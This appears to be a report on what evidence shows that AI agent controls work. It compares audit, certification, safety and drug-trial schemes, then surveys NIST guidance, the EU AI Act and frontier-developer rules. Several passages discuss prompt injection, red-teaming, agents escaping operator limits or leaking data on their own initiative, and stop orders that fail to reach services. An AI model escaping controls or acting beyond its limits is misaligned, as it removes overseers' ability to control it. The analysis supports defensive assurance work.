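Medicine has tested drugs on randomly chosen groups since the 1940s, and a company can test a control in a similar way during a staged release. Auditors, security laboratories and safety engineers use other methods. Each method accepts specific evidence for a specific claim, and many of its failures come from something the claim didn't cover.

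### Auditing whether a control ran

SOC 2 is an audit scheme for companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers. The US accountants' institute AICPA introduced it in 2011, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. An outside accounting firm does the audit, and the audited company pays for it.

In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether suitable controls exist on a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked as designed throughout a period. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives the period as 6 to 18 months, while arc42 gives a minimum of 3 months and a typical range of 6 to 12 months.

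The company's managers describe their system and assert in writing that the description is fair, as Blanco-Best (2022) explains in a statement on health plan cybersecurity. The auditor then gives an opinion. According to the compliance firm TrustNet, the work for a Type 2 report includes defining a population of events, choosing a sample and analysing any exceptions.

Suppose the office agent held 5,000 outgoing messages for approval during the period, and the auditor examines 25 of them. All 25 have a recorded approval. The 95% upper bound on the share that left without one is:

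1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

On this evidence alone, more than 500 messages could have gone out unapproved. An auditor who also inspects the software that holds the messages can be more confident. But even a complete set of approvals doesn't show that employees read the messages or that the rule prevented any leaks.

A Type 2 audit is good evidence that a control keeps running in one company's live systems, which a benchmark can't show. An auditor who sampled exchanges from every Anthropic platform would probably have noticed the filters that were missing for 11 months, but one whose agreed scope left out the human feedback platforms would have missed them.

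The password manager LastPass advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports before attackers stole backups of its customers' password vaults in 2022. The attackers got the keys they needed through an engineer's home computer. Every control on an auditor's list can operate correctly while an attacker takes a route the list doesn't cover, so the theft doesn't prove that the auditor was wrong.

### Certifying a product against attackers

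Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products, such as the chips in identity cards. The vendor makes specific claims about all or part of the product. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor pays, checks those claims. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. BSI (2026), Germany's information security authority, named TÜV Informationstechnik as the laboratory for one Infineon smartcard chip.

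Evaluation levels run from EAL 1 to EAL 7 and describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, so a high level doesn't mean the product does more to protect its user. The Infineon chip has EAL 5. Countries outside Europe's own scheme don't have to accept all of that evaluation, because the worldwide arrangement covers evaluations only up to EAL 2, or EAL 4 for products that follow a jointly written profile, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*.

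The laboratory also attacks the product. It rates each possible attack by how much time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it would require. The chip's certificate includes the most demanding grade of this analysis. Buyers therefore know roughly how strong an attacker the laboratory considered, which they couldn't learn from an attack success rate alone.

Even this scrutiny missed a serious flaw called ROCA. To save time, Infineon's software built its secret keys from prime numbers of a special form, which left an attacker far fewer possibilities to search. Researchers discovered this in 2017 by studying keys the chips had produced. Janovsky, a security researcher, traces the flaw through two German and three French certificates, which were linked because certified products reuse certified components.

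anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) recounts that Estonia used the chips in its state identity cards, which citizens can also use to vote. The government cited an estimate that election fraud would cost about €60 billion, which is the cost of breaking 750,000 cards at the quoted €80,000 each. But SecurityWeek reports the objection that 10% of the cards could be enough to make a difference, and that the researchers had already cut the cost per card from $80,000 to $20,000. Together, these two changes divide the cost of the attack by 40, to about €1.5 billion. That is still a lot of money, but the drop shows how much an estimate of security depends on what the attacker wants.

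In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French laboratory NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw through which someone holding an Infineon-based security key could copy it. NinjaLab wrote that about 80 evaluations at the highest levels had missed the flaw over 14 years. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of 80 misses would have been:

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%

Either each evaluation was much less likely than that to find the flaw, or the laboratories all missed it for the same reason. The eighty certificates were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI recertified some computer security chips after their makers patched the flaw, and found that the German identity card was not vulnerable.

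The scheme's organisers don't promise that nobody will find such flaws. BSI (2026) states on a July certificate that the certificate isn't an endorsement of the product. In *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), the industry association Eurosmart wrote that certificates at the time showed compliance on the day of certification, with no guarantee afterwards. It expected continuous monitoring to improve this.

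FIPS 140 is a narrower US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and guards the keys. Accredited laboratories test whether a module correctly uses approved methods. One approved method for generating random numbers was safe only if an internal key stayed secret, but FIPS 140-2 didn't require that. Janovsky describes how Cohney, Green and Heninger reviewed 1,411 certificates in search of affected products and found twelve whose certification documents described a fixed key written into the code. These products had met their specification despite this flaw.

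A certified safeguard can also fail because of a flaw outside the certified module's boundary. In 2010, a German security firm showed that it could unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without the password. The drives had FIPS 140-2 certificates, and their encryption was sound. But a program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive the same unlocking code every time. A company that buys a certified permission engine for its agent faces the same risk if the scaffold around the engine can be made to skip it.

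### Failure rates for safety functions

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, for instance by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. It accepts a claim about how rarely such a function fails. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target for functions that act only occasionally and another for those in frequent or continuous use:

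| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

Engineers choose the level by first deciding how often the harm would be tolerable. If dangerous pressure occurs once a year and one accident in 500 years is tolerable, the function may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

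The office agent's approval rule would not qualify for any level. In the invented test described at the start, 40 attacks succeeded without the rule and 6 succeeded with it. If those 6 were among the original 40, the rule failed 15% of the times it was needed, and SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most 10%.

Testers can estimate how often a part breaks from wear, but software doesn't wear out. It fails whenever a particular condition triggers a mistake in the design, so engineers must also show that they used suitable methods to prevent and find such mistakes. The manufacturer ABB's *SIL Methodology* calls the evidence "far more than a quantitative exercise". Depending on the risk, another person, another department or an outside organisation may assess it.

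For equipment already in service, the standard offers a "proven in use" route. Cristal Standards (2026), a consultancy, lists its conditions as a stable and documented history, a matching environment, no significant design changes, and a record of investigated failures. Cristal Standards ties this route to hardware failure rates and requires separate evidence about design mistakes. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* instead treats it as part of Route 2S, which covers evidence about design mistakes. The second use matters more for agent controls because most of them are software.

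By the same arithmetic as for other rare failures, showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand valves would take about three and a half years to accumulate those hours. An agent vendor with 10,000 customers could do it in four months, so the ban on significant changes, such as a new model, is a bigger obstacle than the number of hours.

Certified safety equipment can also fail in ways that its failure rate doesn't cover. In 2017, attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These were Triconex controllers, certified for use up to SIL 3. A mistake in the attackers' code seems to have triggered the shutdown that led to their discovery. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 had already called for engineers to consider foreseeable malicious acts, but a rate calculated from random breakdowns can't predict how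 often someone will disable a controller on purpose.

### Trials and demonstrations in real conditions

A drug company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases before approval. Phase 1 mainly checks safety and dosage in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment, then compare the results. After approval, phase 4 studies look for effects that are rarer or take longer to appear. The company normally pays for the trials, while a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data and can refuse approval.

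Medical researchers call a drug's benefit under trial conditions its efficacy and its benefit in ordinary care its effectiveness. If a tablet prevents 80% of cases of an illness in people who take it daily, but only half of patients remember to and the rest get no benefit, it prevents 40% in ordinary care. The approval rule has the same problem when it moves from a test with attentive reviewers to an office where reviewers leave half the requests unread. For agent controls, "effectiveness" has a broader meaning than in medicine and can refer to any stated conditions, including a laboratory's.

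The painkiller Vioxx shows how much it matters what a drug is compared with. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and a trial the next year found several times as many heart attacks with it as with naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so Merck, which made Vioxx, could argue that naproxen had protected people's hearts. A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo and found about 1.5 serious heart and circulation problems per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.8 with the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. The extra risk in that trial became apparent only after 18 months, so a shorter trial might have missed it.

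If a test compares a new agent filter only with an old one and has no unfiltered run, it leaves the same kind of doubt as the naproxen trial.

Engineers at NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how far a technology has come. The scale has nine levels. Four of them correspond to stages in the office agent's development:

| Level | What engineers have demonstrated | Equivalent for the office agent |
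|---|---|---|
| 4 | A component works in a laboratory | The approval rule runs with simulated mail |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The agent and rule run in a copy of a company's mail system |
| 7 | A prototype works in an operational environment | Several teams use them for real work |
| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in real missions | Customers have used the product successfully |

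Tallam's Five-Plane engine, with its simulated agent and enforcement tools, would be at about level 3 or 4. The scale helps stop vendors from presenting a laboratory demonstration as field experience. But it measures maturity, and a mature control may still prevent very little harm. The project's own engineers often propose the level, although large programmes may add an independent review.

A high level also applies only to a particular environment. The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 4 had flown successfully many times when engineers reused part of it on Ariane 5. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, so a number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The rocket destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight in 1996. Under NASA's guidance, proven technology drops back to about level 5 when it moves to a new design and environment,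 until engineers have tested it there. Connecting a proven agent control to a new scaffold is a similar change.

### Testing security products

Independent laboratories also attack firewalls, antivirus programs and similar products, then publish how well each one did. This scheme is the most like a benchmark for agent controls, and it shows why checking a list of functions is a poor substitute for testing with attacks. SecureIQLab (2026) tested 12 cloud firewalls, which averaged 94.3% on compliance but stopped only 48.7% of advanced attempts to evade detection.

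SecureIQLab paid for this test itself, but it offers vendors report reprints and badge licences (SecureIQLab, 2026), which are worth more to a vendor with a good result. That doesn't show bias, but buyers should know about this source of income.

Vendors also have a reason to tune their products to the test. In 2015, the laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had submitted an antivirus product with Bitdefender's detection engine switched on. That engine was off in the version most of Qihoo's users received, so the test results were correct for the submitted version but didn't show how well most users were protected. The laboratories withdrew the awards they had given Qihoo that year.

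A laboratory can prevent this by buying the product anonymously and keeping its attacks secret, but then the vendor can't catch the laboratory's mistakes. In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, another Texas laboratory, to block publication of a poor result for its product. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the result. Two years later, as part of a settlement, NSS Labs retracted it and acknowledged that it had tested the product without properly enabling its prevention features.

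NSS Labs had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), accusing them of conspiring to restrict independent tests. It later dropped the case. AMTSO's standard calls for laboratories to publish their test plans and notify vendors in advance, which lets vendors correct errors but also prepare for the test. A sensible compromise is to show vendors the configuration and general method before the test, and the individual attacks only afterwards.

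### The new tests of AI protection

NSS Labs closed in 2020 and has since returned under the same name. In April 2026, it announced a method for testing "AI protection systems", which it defines as products that work outside the model or agent to enforce policy, monitor interactions and reduce harmful behaviour (NSS Labs, 2026). An approval rule sold as a separate product would fit that definition.

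NSS Labs says in the announcement that its tests cover eight areas, including prompt injection, data leaks, policy errors and the security of tool calls. It promises hundreds of thousands of attack variations and says vendors don't get "full visibility" of the test cases beforehand. The number of variations means less if many are rewordings of one attack. Limited visibility would make it harder for vendors to tune their products to the tests, but how much harder depends on what they see.

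NSS Labs will also test each product only on the features its vendor has publicly documented. This is fair to a product with a narrow purpose, but two products' scores may cover different risks. For example, a filter that makes no claim about tool calls could score higher than a broader product that tries to control them and sometimes fails. Buyers need to see which areas were not tested next to each score.

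In late July 2026, NSS Labs listed the method on its website but no results for any AI protection system, and none seem to have appeared since. NSS Labs' *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (2026), published in June, reports a score of 98.85%, but that score is for a cloud security service and is not evidence about AI agents.

SecureIQLab planned a rival test with 32 scenarios, eight of which check whether a product wrongly blocks harmless text (*Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation*, 2026). The test also penalises products that stop an attack without recording it. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) gives a publication date of 20 July, but no results seem to be public either.

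The closest available results come from SecureIQLab's August test of 12 web firewalls, which included some attacks on language models. SecureIQLab reports that nine products stopped every prompt injection and that the lowest score was 35%. Its announcement gives a total of 1,608 attacks of all kinds but no separate number for prompt injections, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the miss rate for the nine products with perfect scores. Each product also received the same 1,452 harmless web requests. Four blocked none, and one blocked 275 (18.9%). These results help a buyer compare web firewalls, but they don't show whether an agent behind one would still send a confidential file to an outsider.

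Buyers may see test claims that are harder to interpret. F5 (2026), a security vendor, advertises "up to 98.4% security efficacy in independent testing" for its AI guardrails, where "up to" means the best result, not the usual one. In China, 东方网's *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026) reports that a Huawei product was among the first "AI firewalls" to pass tests by a laboratory of a national standards institute. The article describes a network firewall that uses AI to recognise attacks, not a control on an agent, and gives no attack success rate.

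### Which assumptions hold for agents

Each scheme depends on assumptions about the product and how it can fail. Four of these assumptions determine how much an agent developer can borrow: the product stays the same, engineers know how it can fail, trials are independent, and nobody is trying to make it fail.

Agents usually don't stay the same after they are tested, because vendors replace models and customers add tools and edit rules. A permission engine with fixed code can stay the same for years, so a laboratory could certify it much as it certifies a chip. The certificate would cover the engine but not the agent around it. SOC 2 handles change better because the auditor can examine how a company approves and tests each update, but a company can follow its update procedure perfectly and still install a worse model.

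Safety engineers can list most of the ways a valve can fail, but nobody can do this for an office agent, which may find a route that no rule covers, such as a calendar invitation. Drug trials are a better guide because researchers can count heart attacks without knowing how a drug causes them. The trial that exposed Vioxx's heart risk was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. A randomised comparison of agent controls could also reveal unexpected harm, if the harm is common enough and somebody records it.

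In most drug trials, one patient's reaction has no effect on another's. Offices whose agents share a model are less independent, and an attacker who finds a message that works on one agent can send it to all of them.

IEC 61508 has a method for a similar problem in machinery. Engineers estimate β, the share of a safeguard's failures that would also disable its backup. If each of two safeguards fails with probability p, then:

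chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the formula gives about 51 in a million, or 51 times the figure for independent controls. Developers could apply the formula to an agent's controls, but they have little data for estimating β. An attacker who looks for shared weaknesses can also make β much higher than it would be if failures happened by chance.

Valves and most drugs don't normally face an adversary. Antibiotics are an exception because bacteria evolve resistance, so an old trial can overstate how well the drug works today. Attackers adapt deliberately and much faster than bacteria. Of these schemes, only Common Criteria and security product tests routinely have testers attack the whole product. ROCA and EUCLEAK show that skilled attackers can miss a flaw for years even when the product stays the same, and with an agent they have less time before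 the next update.

| Scheme | Claim it accepts | Who tests | Documented failure | Main difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls suited their purpose on a date (Type 1) or also worked over a period (Type 2) | Accounting firm | LastPass theft, 2022 | A control can run without reducing harm |
| Common Criteria | A product version meets stated security claims | Licensed laboratory, with a national authority | ROCA and EUCLEAK | The agent changes after certification |
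| FIPS 140 | A module uses approved cryptography correctly | Accredited laboratory | USB drives, 2010 | The weak point may be outside the module |
| IEC 61508 | Dangerous failures are rarer than a target | Assessor whose independence depends on the risk | Attack on Triconex controllers, 2017 | Failures are deliberate and hard to list |
| Drug trials | Benefits outweigh harms in a defined group | Drug company, with a regulator's review | Vioxx, withdrawn 2004 | Agents share models, and attackers adapt |
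| Readiness levels | A technology has worked in a stated environment | Often the project's engineers | Ariane 5 shows the danger of reuse | Each new workplace is a new environment |
| Security product tests | A product stopped a share of the test attacks | Private laboratory | Qihoo 360's test version, 2015 | The customer's configuration may differ |

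## What evidence do current AI standards and laws ask for?

SOC 2 and Common Criteria were designed without AI agents in mind, but governments and standards bodies have begun to publish documents that cover AI. These documents differ greatly in the proof they ask for. For the office agent's approval rule, a company could be asked to show that the rule exists, that its design suits the risk, that it operates as designed, or that it reduces harm. A written policy is enough to show that the rule exists, but showing that it reduces harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

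Most of the American documents on agents are voluntary. The main European testing duties are law, but they don't apply until December 2027.

### What companies asked NIST for

Riggs and colleagues summarised industry's answers to NIST's January request in May 2026. They report wide agreement that security worries are holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards.

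Industry groups asked NIST to publish reference implementations, among other things, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One of them, TechNet, also wanted a focus on "real-world testing". Much of what the groups requested would help companies build controls rather than find out how well they work.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, asked more directly for measurement. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls for repeatable ways to measure both an agent's reliability and its resistance to prompt injection, and for NIST to enable adversarial testing in highly realistic production environments. Because the Forum represents companies that build the most capable agents, its request is good evidence that those companies had no agreed methods of this kind in early 2026.

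### Examine, interview and test

NIST already has a general method for assessing security controls. Its publication SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, and the companion SP 800-53A explains how to assess them. US federal agencies use both. An assessor has three methods, which would work like this for the approval rule:

- **Examine:** read the written policy, the software's settings and the records of past approvals.
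- **Interview:** ask the employees who approve messages how they decide.
- **Test:** send a message to an outside address and check that the software holds it.

The assessor then marks each requirement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Tests can be basic, with no knowledge of the software's internals, or comprehensive, with detailed knowledge of them. The organisation chooses the methods and their depth according to how much assurance it needs, so two marks of "satisfied" may reflect very different amounts of work.

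A thorough assessment gives good evidence that a control exists and operates. It is weaker evidence that the control prevents harm, because many requirements refer back to the organisation's own policy. For example, the catalogue's control on information flow requires a system to enforce the flows the organisation approved. If the policy omits calendar invitations, an assessor can still mark the requirement as satisfied. Interviews have a similar weakness, since an employee who approves everything may still describe a careful routine.

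The catalogue includes penetration testing, in which testers attack a system, but NIST's standard selections of controls include it only for high-impact systems, where a failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. The organisation decides which systems to attack and how often, and the catalogue sets no maximum attack success rate. An optional addition calls for red-team exercises, which imitate a real adversary's attempts, but none of the standard selections include them.

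NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. Its August 2025 proposal included one overlay for a single agent and another for several agents working together. A company can use an overlay to decide which controls an agent needs and how to adjust them, but even if it adopts the whole overlay, it still has to find out how often its agent leaks data.

### Working examples from a NIST laboratory

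NIST's most detailed project on agent controls is about identity. An agent often uses a person's account and permissions on a company's systems, so the records can't show whether the person or the agent acted. In the first post of a series on the subject, NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's ten principles on 27 October, and Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent's access should be minimal, short-lived and revocable, and humans should become involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should leave a record that it can't alter.

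The tenets are meant to work together. In a confused deputy attack, somebody without authority tricks a program that has it. An outsider who can't open the company's guest list might, for instance, send the office agent a message that causes it to forward the list. Stopping this takes four of the protections at once, according to Biometric Update:

- The agent's authority comes from an identifiable user.
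- That authority covers no more than the task needs.
- The policy is separate from the agent's own decisions.
- Deterministic software decides on access.

This makes sense as a design, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. A demonstration in which all four protections together block the attack doesn't show how much each contributes or what happens when a company installs only three.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) sought industry's views through a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and received more than 600 responses. The project's final product will be a practice guide. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* quotes the centre's plan to describe example implementations that it builds in its own laboratories with commercial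 products.

The NCCoE's examples will be reference implementations, though better ones than most. Tallam simulated the network, login and data systems around the Five-Plane engine, whereas the NCCoE plans to use commercial products. Its examples could therefore show that different vendors' products work together, and a company could copy the configuration. But earlier guides in the series typically warn that their security analysis is neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise. Unless the NCCoE does more testing this time, its guide will support the claim that the architecture can be built, but not that the controls are effective.

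NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, so a vendor who claims that a product already satisfies all ten needs to explain how.

### The October practices

Eleven days before the tenets, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Unlike the tenets, the practices address agents that break out of their limits while a developer trains or tests them. The document calls such systems "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.

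Several of the practices are only about having controls in place. Operators should limit an agent's access, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to shut it down quickly. Another practice is to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, which is sensible after the summer's break-ins.

Under the practices, operators should also use both humans and AI systems to "test and red-team" a control before deploying it. This requires more than a working demonstration, because somebody has to try to defeat the control. But the practice doesn't specify what the attackers should know, how many attempts they get, when they should stop or what success rate is acceptable. An operator could truthfully report that it had red-teamed a control after one engineer spent an afternoon on it or after a month-long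 contest.

AI attackers are an exception, and operators should use them only where an action outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. This is prudent, but it may mean that only humans test the controls that protect the most important systems, and people can try far fewer attacks than software can. NIST, NSA and CISA list red-teaming for critical systems as an area for future work.

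The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should work with independent auditors and evaluators to assess their controls, monitoring and incident detection. Training or deployment should start only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes those leaders responsible for the decision, but they can be satisfied by weak evidence.

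The most demanding requests apply after an incident. According to the National Law Review's summary, operators should rebuild the affected systems and check that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. They should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

Replaying a past incident with the new control in place comes closer than most of these tests to measuring a reduction in harm, because the original incident shows what happened without the control. But if the control catches that one incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 95%, so we learn almost nothing about how it would handle other incidents.

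### Which failures count

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an attacker, instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. If the office agent leaks a file because of a planted message, the leak therefore isn't a control incident, but it may be one if the agent sends the file on its own initiative.

The distinction helps investigators separate an agent's own behaviour from an attacker's, but it can mislead anyone who judges a control by the number of control incidents. An office with twelve leaks in a year, ten after prompt injections and two on the agent's own initiative, would record at most two control incidents. The other ten might be cybersecurity incidents under existing rules, so the office would need to keep both counts to learn how well its approval rule works.

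A TechRadar article criticises the definition for this gap. It also objects that the practices call for monitoring the model, the scaffold, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens that a deployed agent uses. The author sells security services to companies that might become victims, so he has a commercial interest in wider monitoring. But he is right that logs kept by the receiving system are valuable evidence, because the agent can't easily alter them.

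The practices mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and "may also apply" to companies that deploy these agents. The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review predict that they will become the benchmark for deciding whether a company acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A company that wanted to rely on the practices in court would still have to show what its red-teaming involved.

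### Secret test data and secret criteria

In July 2026, NIST launched a testing programme designed to prevent leakage of test data. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts can submit original datasets, which NIST keeps from model developers. Developers submit models and see how their models' scores compare with others on the same measures. NIST promises that no model will train on the data.

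This arrangement would suit a benchmark for agent controls, because vendors couldn't tune a filter to attacks they hadn't seen. But the programme currently tests models that interpret images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and scores on those tasks don't show whether a control such as an approval rule works.

The White House keeps much more than the data secret in its separate framework for voluntary tests of frontier models. Axios reported in August that the government wouldn't publish the framework. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, objects that outsiders won't know the criteria, the evaluators or which companies take part. It accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay classified.

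When the criteria are hidden as well as the test items, a buyer can't tell whether a passing model resisted 99% of attacks or 50%, or whether the test included any agents.

### Evidence from live use

NIST has done less work on AI systems after deployment. NIST (2026) used three workshops and the research literature to review how deployed AI systems are monitored. It found repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, two of the main ways to learn whether a control works in a real office.

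NIST is working on some of that guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the agency's plans to revise its general advice on incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST is also looking at how logging should change so that investigators can reconstruct what an AI system did. Better logs would make failures easier to find and count.

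### Whether a stop order arrived

Logs can be misleading even when every entry is true. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, deals with orders to stop or restrict an agent. Suppose a manager tells the office agent to stop while it is sending mail. Abak separates seven facts that a log might lump together as "stopped":

1. The manager decided to stop the agent.
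2. The software created and issued the order.
3. The order left the manager's system.
4. The software had identified the mail service as a place the order must reach.
5. The mail service received and recognised the order.
6. The mail service applied it or refused it.
7. Somebody observed that the agent had stopped sending mail.

Evidence that one step happened doesn't show that a later one did. An order can get lost after it leaves the manager's system, or the mail service can apply it without affecting a message already on its way. If the service sends no report, the manager can't tell whether it applied the order, because it may have done so and failed to report it.

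The problem grows when an agent works through several services. If mail and calendar both confirm the order but file storage doesn't answer, the two confirmations are no evidence about file storage. Abak therefore tracks the order separately for each service and allows an overall result of "inconclusive". Suppose there are ten services, and each applies a stop order 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is:

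0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

About one stop order in ten would leave the agent able to act somewhere, but a log that recorded only whether each order was sent would show no failures.

Ten confirmations don't prove that the agent has stopped if the company left an eleventh route, such as a web browser, off its list. Abak treats the completeness of the list as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. An independent observer must also be outside the control of both the sender and the service that applies the order. A different process name or signing key isn't enough to show this.

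These distinctions would give an auditor much better evidence that a stop mechanism operated. They wouldn't show that stopping was the right decision or that it prevented harm, and Abak excludes both questions. The document is an individual draft by an independent researcher, dated September 2026. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard, so its "MUST" requirements bind only those who choose to follow it.

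### Thresholds in European law

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest testing duties of the laws discussed here, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. An office agent that sends mail and books rooms would normally not be high-risk, but it would be if it also ranked job applicants.

The provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The system must also resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour, and the provider must state in the instructions for buyers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested.

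Fixing a threshold in advance is good practice because it stops a provider from choosing one after seeing the result, but the Act gives no number. Suppose one provider of a recruitment agent sets a maximum attack success rate of 10% and measures 6%, while a rival sets 1% and measures 2%. The first passes its own test and the rival fails, even though attacks on the rival's agent succeeded a third as often. The Act does require the threshold to be appropriate for the agent's purpose, so a regulator could object that 10% isn't appropriate for recruitment, but would have to argue the point case by case.

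The thresholds also apply to the system as a whole. If 2% of attacks on the recruitment agent succeed, the approval rule may have stopped the rest, or the model may have resisted nearly all of them without the rule. The Act doesn't require a run without the rule to determine which happened.

The Act's requirements for human oversight are mainly about good design. A person must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and the provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Companies that use the system must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions don't require anyone to measure how often tired reviewers miss harmful requests.

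Providers of most of these high-risk systems assess their own compliance. An independent body is involved in some cases, such as certain biometric systems and products that already need outside certification.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a vendor who says that a recruitment agent "complies with the AI Act" can't be referring to high-risk duties already in force.

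European standards bodies are using the time to draft standards on risk management, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. A provider who follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. Providers will therefore have a strong reason to attack their own agents and report the results if the standards specify how to do so, but many will only document a procedure if that is all the standards require.

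Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the largest general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial tests of those models. This produces evidence sooner, but testing a model alone doesn't show how well a particular company's approval rule works when applied to it.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers a company's whole system for managing AI. An outside body can certify that the company meets it. The company assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs and explains its choices, including why it left out any of the controls the standard lists. It must then monitor the management system, audit it internally and correct any problems.

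A certificate is therefore evidence that somebody is responsible for the approval rule and that the company reviews its work. This is somewhat useful for agents because they change often, and a company with a good review process is more likely to retest a rule after switching models. As with SOC 2, though, a company can follow its process well and still have a weak control. The standard requires the company to evaluate how well its management system performs but lets it choose what to measure, so two certified companies could have attack success rates of 1% and 40%.

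### What frontier developers must publish

Other rules apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer applies safeguards against catastrophic risks, reviews whether they are adequate, and uses outside parties to assess how well the safeguards work.

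This law is unusual among the documents here in explicitly mentioning the effectiveness of safeguards. However, it only requires developers to describe their approach and follow it, and doesn't set a level of effectiveness. It is also concerned with disasters, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which are far more serious than an agent leaking a customer's contract.

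Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the companies would "self-police" their development of AI. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so the auditor's published findings would be more useful to a buyer than a company's signature.

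Independent ratings can put some pressure on developers to go further. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates developers' safety frameworks partly on whether they offer proof that the planned safeguards are sufficient and partly on whether outsiders verify that proof, so listing safeguards isn't enough for full marks. But the ratings are based on what developers have written, not on tests of the safeguards themselves.

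### How the documents compare

None of these documents requires a company to measure how often harm occurs with and without a control. The European thresholds and the American replay come closest to requiring this. The table lists the most demanding evidence first.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Strongest evidence it asks for | What that evidence can show |
|---|---|---|---|
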